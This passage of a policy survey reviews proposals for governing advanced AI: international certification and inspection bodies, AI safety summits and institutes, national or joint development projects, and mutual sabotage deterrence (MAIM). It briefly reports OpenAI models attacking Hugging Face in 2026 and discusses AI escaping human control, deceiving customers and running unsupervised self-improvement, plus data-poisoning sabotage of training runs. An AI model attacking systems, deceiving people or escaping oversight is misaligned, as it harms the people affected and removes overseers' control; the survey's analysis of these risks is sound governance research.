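| Distributor of benefits (Gavi, the vaccine alliance) | Governments, companies and charities | Buys or commissions AI and supplies it | Donors | Can withhold access |

### Panels and forums

A scientific panel could help governments agree on a danger before it causes harm. The UN's climate panel had a large body of research to summarise. One recent assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, and almost two decades of international assessments preceded the panel. But research on the risks of advanced AI is much thinner, and companies hold much of the data. Governments also approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which gives them a stake in the findings but also a chance to weaken them. Ho and colleagues doubt that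 a panel with broad political membership could reach a useful consensus on AI, and suggest that smaller, less formal groups might keep up with AI better.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led an international report on AI safety, which appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full before the Paris summit of February 2025. The UN later set up its own panel.

A forum for setting norms that includes nearly every country may agree only on what nobody objects to. A smaller forum can go further, but the countries it leaves out have little reason to follow its rules. The choice of subject may matter as much as the membership. *International AI Institutions* cites research finding that American and Chinese engineers readily work together on technical standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. It might therefore be easier to start with methods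 for testing whether a model can help make a weapon than with a statement of values.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) was the most detailed of the 2023 proposals. It proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state supervises its airlines. ICAO cannot ground planes itself, but the United States can bar a country's airlines if their government's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the European Union have similar rules. Ports can likewise detain or turn away ships from countries that fail maritime audits. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force checks whether countries' laws against money laundering work in practice and lists the countries with weak controls.

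IAIO standards might require a country to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that do a lot of training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to account for their chips and refuse to rent them to unlicensed developers. The two thresholds are consistent, since 1,000 H100s would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Trager and colleagues expected the compute threshold to need regular adjustment, and the EU's presumption of systemic risk now starts at ten times that level, 10²⁵ FLOP.

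National regulators would oversee their own companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to see leading developers' secrets. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. Member states would not export advanced chips to uncertified countries or import products containing AI from them.

The IAIO could also make enforcing these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Countries usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but a member that kept trading with the offender would then risk losing its own certificate. However, if one very large market left, others might follow.

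### A country that fails its audit

Suppose a country has passed the right licensing law, but its regulator has six employees and has never asked a data centre for its records. IAIO auditors discover that a local cloud company rented 8,000 H100s to an unlicensed developer for 60 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 17 times the licensing threshold. The country fails the audit because it does not enforce its licensing law.

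The IAIO withdraws the country's certificate and publishes its reasons. Laws that the other members have already passed then take effect, and the United States and Taiwan stop sending the country advanced chips. Its existing chips still work, but its developers fall further behind with each new generation. A foreign carmaker that uses design software from the country must replace it to keep selling cars in member states. If the country's AI companies export $3 billion a year and 70 percent of that goes to members, the country could lose $2.1 billion a year in exports, while a competent regulator might cost $50 million.

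So the country has good reason to comply. It could punish the cloud company, let the IAIO monitor its data centres while it trains more staff, and ask for a new audit. Something similar happened in aviation after ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016. ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there, and Kyrgyzstan resolved a serious safety concern.

The unlicensed model is harder to deal with. If its developer has published the weights, people in member states may already be running it, and customs officers cannot tell which model helped design a car. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export rules would have to change.

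A great power would also feel the penalties less. China already has limited access to American chips and held back the H200s it was allowed to buy, so a chip ban would add little. If the United States failed an audit, members would have to give up the best AI models and most of the world's advanced chips. Certification would therefore put the most pressure on middle-sized countries. Trager and colleagues also exclude military and intelligence AI from certification because they expect arms control to take longer.

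Differences between national laws would complicate the audits. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that some jurisdictions, including Peru, France and Singapore, use only absolute prohibitions, while others allow activities under certain conditions. An agreement written for one approach would fit the other badly. Auditors could avoid some of this problem by judging results, as they do in finance. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) points to existing networks through which countries recognise each other's certification bodies, though someone would have to extend them to AI. They would help more with certifying products than with judging whether a government enforces its laws.

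Setting the standards could also reveal secrets. If a developer found a much more efficient training method, the IAIO would need to lower its threshold, but the developer's government might not want rivals to know the method existed. The IAEA shows intelligence from its members to very few staff. A government could also recommend a new threshold without explaining it, but other members might not believe it was necessary.

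### Inspectors

Some proposals would create an international inspectorate to examine developers and data centres directly. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes one of the most ambitious designs, a UN body with an assembly of member states, an executive council to enforce its decisions, a scientific board and an ethics commission. It would ban unauthorised AGI development, coordinate an international research programme and share out the benefits.

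Christoph expects the body to take five to seven years to become fully operational. If governments had started when the proposal appeared in autumn 2024, the body would be ready between 2029 and 2031. Jaffe and Sherburn's updated forecast has superintelligence arriving in late 2028.

The threshold also needs revision. Christoph treats training runs above 1,000 petaflop-days as one sign of AGI development, but that is about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A body using that threshold would have to supervise many ordinary models.

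Access is the weakest point of any inspectorate. Some critics in the Institute for Law & AI's review think states would never agree to such close oversight, even if it were technically possible. Another suggests copying the IAEA's advisory missions instead, in which outside experts assess how prepared a country is to regulate a nuclear programme. States would find such missions much easier to accept, but the missions would not catch a government determined to cheat.

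### Emergency response and shared benefits

Far fewer proposals deal with what happens after something goes wrong. One would create a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the group of central bankers and financial regulators that watches for threats to the financial system. The board would coordinate national regulators and might block uploads of very dangerous open-weight models. Another proposal would introduce international alerts about particular AI systems, like Interpol's "red notices" for wanted people. Developers could challenge an alert before an arbitration board.

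A fast reporting system might have alerted OpenAI sooner when its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But a government may hesitate to report an accident if it expects reporting to harm the country. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in 2021, other countries banned travel from the region. An alert may also come too late if the model's weights are already public.

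Bodies that distribute benefits are meant to give more countries a reason to take part. The Frontier AI Collaborative would use money from governments and development programmes to buy access to models or to fund models suited to neglected languages and regions. It could offer these models only to countries that accept safety rules. Ho and colleagues also suggest using its models to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers find them.

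A model that can do that can probably find flaws for an attacker too, so the Collaborative might spread the danger it was meant to reduce. The vaccines Gavi supplies don't pose this problem. Access alone would also do little for a country without reliable electricity, internet connections or trained staff. Open-weight models have since provided some of the access the Collaborative was meant to offer. This makes its reward less valuable, because countries can already download a good model without promising anything in return.

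### Belfield's four institutions

Several of these bodies could support each other. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines four institutions in a design completed in September 2024:

- **National regulation.** Developers would tell their government before a very large training run. Later they would have to show that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually get permission for it. Regulators could also delay a model's release.
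- **An International AI Agency.** It would bring national rules into line with each other, check compliance and promote access to AI. It would start by comparing companies' published promises with their conduct, then monitor data centres remotely, and finally inspect randomly chosen chips for tampering.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency found compliant.
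- **An allied project.** The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training together.

The design relies on access to chips for enforcement. A government could cut off chips to any of its companies that broke the rules, and a country that tolerated such companies could lose access under the agreement. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take an active part at first. Stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement would not help a country for long, because newer chips would soon make its stock uncompetitive.

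Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and divide the world into those who are allowed advanced chips and those who are not. China would probably stay outside, at least at first, but under the agreement it could regain access to chips by accepting verified limits.

Parts of the design now look weaker. Belfield called smuggling relatively small, but Epoch AI now estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. The design also relied on broad American support for export controls, and the Trump administration has since approved sales of the H200 to China. The American reporting rule for large training runs ended four months after Belfield finished the paper. Ansari adds that this and similar plans depend on verification tools that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard. However, the supply of chips is still concentrated,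 so the main source of leverage remains.

### Objections and replies

Treaties are slow. States took more than a decade to agree on the model for the IAEA's full inspections, and about another 25 years to strengthen them. Trager and colleagues reply that some international bodies need no treaty. The International Organization for Standardization began without one, as did ICANN, the private non-profit that manages internet domain names. Governments can also move quickly after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents. But that convention only required them to tell each other about accidents, and agreeing as quickly on intrusive inspections would be much harder.

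**Great-power vetoes** would weaken any body that relied on the UN Security Council for enforcement. Certification avoids this problem because each member enforces it through its own trade laws. A body could also reserve board seats for the leading AI countries, as the IAEA does for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. These arrangements might persuade a great power to join, but could not force it to comply. The Council's five permanent members all wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons, but Trager and colleagues see less common ground among them on AI.

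Many critics object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. They argue that governments do not agree on the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield responds that tests of AI models can produce evidence about the danger, that frontier training needs enormous physical facilities, and that most assessments consider the IAEA a success. However, tests of present models may not settle a dispute about future ones, and the point about facilities applies to training but not to copied models.

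Industry capture is perhaps the hardest problem to prevent by design. Companies have the expertise a regulator needs, and they helped write the early proposals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* had eleven authors, five of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one as a contractor. OpenAI wanted strict control of future superintelligence, but it thought society's likely approaches to the AI systems of the time, including its own products, seemed appropriate. Another critic in the Institute for Law & AI's review fears that central control of frontier AI would mainly benefit today's leading laboratories.

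One possible safeguard is the voting structure of the Forest Stewardship Council, a timber certifier that gives equal power to separate chambers of environmental, social and business members. Another proposal would fund an AI body through unconditional company contributions. Either might limit direct influence, but the body would still depend on developers for much of its information.

### The summits

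Governments chose looser arrangements that they could set up faster. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would take stronger precautions. Governments also said they hoped to have proposals for shared risk thresholds ready by the next summit.

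The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign its final statement, and Vice President JD Vance argued for putting growth ahead of safety. A French commission had recommended a World AI Organization with binding standards, but governments did not create one. Organisers had dropped the word "safety" from the summit's title after Bletchley. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. India called the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit and emphasised development and access.

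The summits gave governments a regular reason to announce new commitments and brought China into the discussion. But each host sets the agenda, and no permanent staff follow up on the commitments. Belfield proposed a standing secretariat to follow up between meetings. It would cost little and require no treaty, and it could make it harder for governments to quietly drop a goal such as the Seoul thresholds.

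The G7 began its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and that October published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 companies have been able to report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on how they apply the code. Outsiders can compare the reports, but nobody inspects the companies to check whether the reports are true.

### Safety institutes and their network

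Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed, and at the Seoul summit ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network. Its members share methods and run joint tests. In July 2025 they examined how to evaluate whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, pose cybersecurity risks or leak sensitive information.

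An institute can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, how well it works without supervision, and how easily users can defeat its safeguards. The institutes' resources vary. Britain's began with £100 million, and Japan's has about 23 employees. The American institute received $10 million in March 2024, less than Anthropic earned in an hour and a half during the third quarter of 2026.

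Most AI safety institutes cannot require developers to submit models for testing. Britain's institute tests models before release only because developers agree to it, as Ansari notes. In spring 2024, many companies had still not given the institutes early access to their best models. A developer can also use a powerful model for its own research long before offering it for testing. This may be the most important gap for the transition beyond human-level AI, because AI that speeds up AI research can be dangerous even if it is never released.

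The EU's AI Office, which belongs to the network, has more power. It can demand information, evaluate models and order changes, and companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. Its authority covers models on the European market, so it too has little control over a model that an American developer uses only internally.

Several institutes have changed their focus. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which observers took as a sign that it would not work on matters such as bias or free speech. That December the network, which Britain coordinates, also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

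The American institute changed the most. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the government's official term for AI, though some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The centre still tests models for national security risks. But Belfield had hoped that an international agency would grow out of the network, and the network's American member now has instructions to resist some of the rules that such an agency would enforce.

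## 2024 to 2026: A national project, a joint project or deterrence

An international agency could inspect AI developers without settling who those developers should be. Since 2024, writers on that question have mostly given four answers. Private companies could build the first superhuman systems under government regulation, the United States could run a national project, or several states could own a joint one. The fourth answer, deterrence, is that nobody should build such systems alone, because each great power would sabotage a rival that tried. Only private development operates today, under fairly light rules. A US government commission has recommended a national project, but the government has left frontier models to companies. The joint project is only a proposal. No states have agreed on a system of deterrence, though the great powers already have the spies and hackers it would need.

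### Private companies or a national project

Leaving AI development to companies keeps the builder separate from the government that regulates it. A ministry that ran the only frontier project would be judging its own safety tests. Several competing companies also spread power more widely than one project would, and probably innovate faster. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that recommends a joint project, concedes both points. Forethought has become more hesitant about its recommendation, partly because it now thinks commercial incentives may do more to solve the alignment problem. A company whose AI deceives its customers will lose them, but this incentive is weaker for models the company uses only for its own research.

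Competition also gives each company a reason to hurry, and companies have not protected their models well. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney wrote in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. A careful company gains little from being ahead if a less careful rival can copy its work.

A national project would try to fix both problems. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing ahead. As Rendall and colleagues recount it, he wanted the United States to compete fiercely so that it could later use part of its lead to work on safety. A country six months ahead could pause for three months when automated research became dangerous, which a country one week ahead could not do. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.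 In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

A government could require security clearances, guard data centres as it guards weapons laboratories, and pool the chips of companies that now compete. The 2013 race model supports part of this argument, since a leader with a bigger lead can be more cautious without being overtaken. But the leader also has to want to be cautious, and Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing global AI dominance and has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

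*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a national race to build superintelligence would defeat itself. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If both assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. A race would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI. Winning it could undermine democracy at home, because a president with the only superintelligence would depend much less on the cooperation of officials, soldiers and voters. Katzke and Futerman therefore think the United States and China face a problem of trust, in which each would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too.

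The argument is weaker if superintelligence would not give a country a decisive advantage. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and would sometimes be unable to. That is a reason for China not to start a war over an American project, and equally for the United States not to start the project as a race.

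### Forethought's joint project

Forethought's proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", is meant to gain the time that a national project offers without giving one country complete control. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply important parts of the chip industry. Other countries and companies worth more than $1 trillion could buy shares and join later. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could enter later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization.

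The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would be divided among all countries that followed the project's rules, and later members and investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have no vote.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Major decisions would include which company does the work, what limits to put on the AI's goals, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. Any four of the smaller founders could therefore block the United States on these decisions.

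The founders' vote could become the only check on the United States. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the other 77 percent, just over two-thirds. Forethought includes the founders' vote in its main proposal but leaves it out of the draft treaty in its appendix. Enforcement is also a major decision, so the United States could use its 52 percent to veto any penalty against itself.

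The design therefore relies partly on physical protections. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country could shut them all down. Forethought suspects that the United States might refuse this. A milder version would give each founding country its own share of the chips, which it could destroy if the others broke the agreement.

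The project would also encrypt its models so that using them required the consent of six founders. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, sets the key as the height at which a fifth-degree curve crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each founder would hold one point on the curve. Because six points determine the curve, any six founders could work out the key, but five would learn nothing about it. This protects a stored model better than a running one, because a data centre generally has to decrypt the weights to use them. A host government that seized the data centre while the model was running might get a working copy.

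Members would promise to get the project's approval before training any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. They would also accept checks to confirm that models they trained themselves could not do much to automate AI research. The limit is ten times California's threshold, and 100,000 H100s would need about 289 days to reach it at the useful speed assumed earlier. The project could change the limit as algorithms improved.

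Inside the project, one or more companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would build AGI, and eventually superintelligence, under contract. Forethought wants training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a run three times larger would put the project about six months ahead, and a run ten times larger would put it a year ahead. The project could use that lead to slow down or pause at dangerous moments. The larger runs would also bring AGI sooner, which Forethought is willing to accept in exchange for a developer that can stop. Someone who doubted that governments would stop would have reason to oppose the larger runs.

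### Why countries would join

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they did not train models above the limit without permission and did not attack members. They could then buy access to the project's AI, trade in AI products and receive a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

Countries in good standing would also share the 10 percent of the project reserved for them, half divided equally among countries and half by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, and 150 countries with seven billion people qualified, each country would receive about $330 million, plus roughly $7 for each inhabitant. That is a lot of money for a small island state. India would receive about $10 billion, which would hardly make up for losing an independent AI programme, so the project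 would have to persuade India mainly through the promises about trade and sovereignty.

The United States would be the hardest country to recruit. Forethought suggests that the other democracies form a coalition first and then bargain with Washington. They could offer money, researchers and secure supplies of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival project, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. Forethought admits that many of these threats are unlikely today. It expects governments to behave differently if they believe an intelligence explosion is close, because countries left out of the project could lose all influence over their future. But the United States would also have the most reason to go ahead alone at that point.

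### Intelsat, CERN and a global monopoly

Intelsat began in 1964 as an international consortium to run communications satellites. The United States started with 61 percent of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from partners holding at least another 12.5 percent. A small group quickly agreed on temporary terms, and permanent terms that reduced American control took effect in 1973. Forethought copies this sequence by proposing a temporary treaty, with permanent rules due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

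The comparison with Intelsat has two problems. First, the United States could not build a useful world satellite network alone, because a link between New York and Paris needs a ground station in France. AGI would be useful without foreign partners, although the chips to build it would be hard to get without them. Second, the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped to set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. A second satellite network did little harm, but a second superintelligence project would mean a race. Delaying permanent rules is also a risk, because five years after AGI, the country with the most control might see no reason to give any of it up.

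CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a looser model. Its member states pay according to their national income but have one vote each. It publishes its results, does no military work, and leaves other laboratories free to do the same research. A similar laboratory for AI could study safety methods or test models for countries without frontier developers. It would be fairly easy to set up because countries would only have to contribute money.

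That openness makes CERN a poor model for building superintelligence, since publishing a dangerous model would give it to everyone. A CERN for AI would also struggle to reach the frontier. CERN's annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs, about as much as Anthropic earned in little more than a week in the third quarter of 2026. Companies could also keep racing outside the laboratory, because it would have no monopoly.

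The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, goes much further than either model. It would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. It would be highly secure, focus on safety and share the benefits among its members. Companies could still build AI for narrow purposes. This would end the race if every capable country joined. But the three deliberately did not address whether the ban was politically possible, and the ban would need much of the same enforcement as the agreements others later proposed to stop development.

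Forethought's project is a compromise between a global monopoly and a national one. Forethought thinks a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but also harder to create and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. The drawback of the compromise is that China might see a large American-led project without Chinese founders as no better than a Manhattan Project.

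### How mutual sabotage would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from that reaction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built an AI that could dominate it or escape human control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

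It would begin with detection, for example if Chinese spies learned that an American company was using 100,000 chips to run AI researchers that design their own successors without human supervision. Hendrycks and colleagues call this process "intelligence recursion" and consider it the clearest sign of a bid for dominance.

China would then make a threat, perhaps by telling Washington privately that it considers the work a danger to its survival and will disrupt it unless the company stops or lets outsiders verify what it is doing. Ideally, the two governments would already have discussed which kinds of project would provoke an attack, so the warning would not surprise Washington.

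If Washington ignored the warning, China could turn to sabotage, which the company might not notice. A bribed or blackmailed employee might corrupt the training data, or hackers might spoil a training run so that the finished model performed badly.

If quiet methods failed, China could escalate by attacking the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station over the internet. Missile strikes on the data centre would come next, then threats against other targets. Since the United States could do the same to China, both would have a reason not to start such a project.

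Hendrycks and colleagues think that some version of this standoff will arise by default, but that governments have to keep it stable. They want states to explain their escalation ladders, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and develop ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also want states to avoid protecting their most advanced projects so well that rivals could stop them only with missiles.

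A company would normally consider it a failure if foreign hackers could reach its data centre, but under MAIM that vulnerability helps keep the peace. It could also let criminals steal the model.

### Can rivals see progress?

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress because better algorithms can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. Spies may also be unable to keep up if progress is fast or spread across many laboratories. Spying could even make matters worse, because stolen information that is detailed enough to judge a rival's progress is probably also enough to help the spy's own side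 catch up.

False alarms are a serious danger. Suppose that one of 20 large projects is attempting recursion, and that intelligence agencies detect such a project 90 percent of the time but also raise the alarm for 5 percent of harmless ones. On average, they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 0.95 false ones, so an alarm is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A government might act on it anyway if it feared that waiting for more evidence would let its rival win.

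In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that frontier data centres are enormous, hot and hard to bury, and that security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is fair, but MAIM would encourage governments to act on poor evidence, so the case for it still has to address poor visibility.

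Even with good intelligence on American AI, China's leaders will not risk a war to stop an intelligence explosion unless they believe one is possible. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expects China to watch American AI closely and to have the skill to do so. But it notes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence. CNAS similarly finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not its main goal.

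### Are the red lines clear?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China would act. If China tolerates a slightly better model each month, it may never see one month's improvement as worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is a usable line and that lines need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out how bad the attack would have to be.

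The line between assisted and autonomous research is harder to see now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. A company could cross it by having its engineers approve plans without reading them, and its data centre would look the same from outside.

States might also have little time to respond. In *Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on what deterrence would need to work, David Abecassis argues that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja point to forecasts of months or years. If Abecassis is right, the line would have to come much earlier, when AI research looked less threatening and an attack was harder to justify.

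### Would anyone believe the threat?

Within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, at RAND, an American research institute. Mazarr later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Smaller-scale sabotage might only delay a project, because its owner could repair the damage or move the work elsewhere. Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, since a country that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it.

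An attack could provoke a much worse response. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be most likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

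Whether China would attack an American AI project depends heavily on how likely it thinks an attack is to lead to war. Suppose China values its present position at 100, domination by the United States at 0 and nuclear war at −200. Suppose also that an attack that doesn't lead to war has a 60 percent chance of stopping the project. If the chance of war is 10 percent, attacking is worthwhile once China thinks it has at least a 47 percent chance of being dominated if it does not attack. If the chance of war is 20 percent, that threshold rises to 88 percent. The numbers are invented, but if the decision is this sensitive to the risk of war, Washington might ignore a threat that Beijing sincerely meant, because each would be guessing at the other's estimates of several things nobody can measure.

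Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival, because it would slow the rival's project, force the rival to spend money on defence, and show how seriously others took the danger. They also say that MAIM resembles American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme more than retaliation between nuclear powers, so the attacker would not need to prove who did what. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

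RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game between the United States and China. It gives some support to the prediction that states will turn to sabotage, but less to the hope that this will be stable. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in the simplest version of the game, each does best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Both sides therefore carry out the threat of sabotage, so it deters neither. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the option of striking first all make the outcome less stable.

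### Resilience instead of sabotage

Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the Cold War analogy backwards, because deterrence worked then because each country could survive a first strike and hit back. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also keep up in AI, improve its intelligence on Chinese progress, and protect its infrastructure well enough that no rival could expect to disable it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient.

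MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, whereas Mazarr would disperse and harden them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to hackers, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles and be dangerously unstable. Hardening looks wise if superintelligence arrives gradually, as Mazarr expects, because no single breakthrough would be worth a war. But it looks much riskier if AI can improve a great deal in a few months, because a frightened rival would have no milder way to intervene than a missile strike.

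### Comparing the four answers

| | Regulated companies | US project | Joint project | Mutual deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of racing** | Fast, at home and abroad | Slower at home, perhaps faster in China | Slower among members; outsiders may race | Slower if rivals believe the threats |
| **Security of model weights** | Weak so far | Potentially the best | Strong on paper, with more countries to protect | Limited on purpose |
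| **Concentration of power** | A few companies | One government | One dominant government with some checks | Two or more rival powers |
| **Legitimacy** | Companies answer to owners and home governments | Only Americans have a vote | Several democracies take part, but most people have little say | No one outside the great powers has a say |
| **Feasibility** | Already operating | One government could start it | Needs the United States to accept limits | Means of attack exist; agreed rules do not |

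A joint project offers the best mix of these qualities if the United States accepts real limits and China either joins or feels safe outside. Neither condition looks close to being met. Regulating companies is the only option that needs no new institution, but regulation in one country cannot stop a race with another. A national project could tighten security quickly but also give rivals more reason to attack.

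Countries could also end up with several of these arrangements at once. Deterrence could give both powers a reason to accept inspections or a joint project, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will. But a joint project that excluded China and trained models ten times larger than anyone else's would look much like the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent, and its kill switches might reassure Canada but not China.

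### War games and tabletop exercises

No country has faced this choice yet, so researchers have asked people to act it out. In the game Intelligence Rising, usually four teams play leading technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. They compete for chips, researchers and data as AI advances. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that companies generally end up racing and often put safety second while assuring governments that it comes first. Governments in the game that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Facilitators also observed that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

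RAND runs shorter exercises about single crises. Rich Girven reports 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours in total. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players per session. The players, who include policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders, act as the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned from intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had already reached what it called AGI and asked for government support. The players had to advise the president.

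The players spent much of their time considering whether the claims were true. Many favoured more investment, looser energy rules and access to government data for American laboratories. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried most about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players with the same facts therefore favoured a race or a truce depending on what they already believed about AGI.

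These exercises cannot show what governments would really do. Intelligence Rising sets up conditions that resemble a race, so it is not surprising that one develops, and its published lessons come largely from the impressions of the people who ran it. In Two Moonshots, the players represented only the American government. The script had China race, although whether China would do so is one of the main things in dispute. Six sessions are also very few. Even if all six groups had favoured the policy, that result would occur about one time in 20 when only 61 percent of such groups favoured it.

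RAND says its exercises are meant to prepare officials, not predict events. They can do that by showing what information officials would lack. For example, the government has no quick way to check a company's claim to have built AGI. CNAS recommends another exercise to explore when and how Washington might try to block Chinese work on AGI. That exercise would be more informative if experts on Chinese policy played Beijing and were free to decide that China had no interest in a race.

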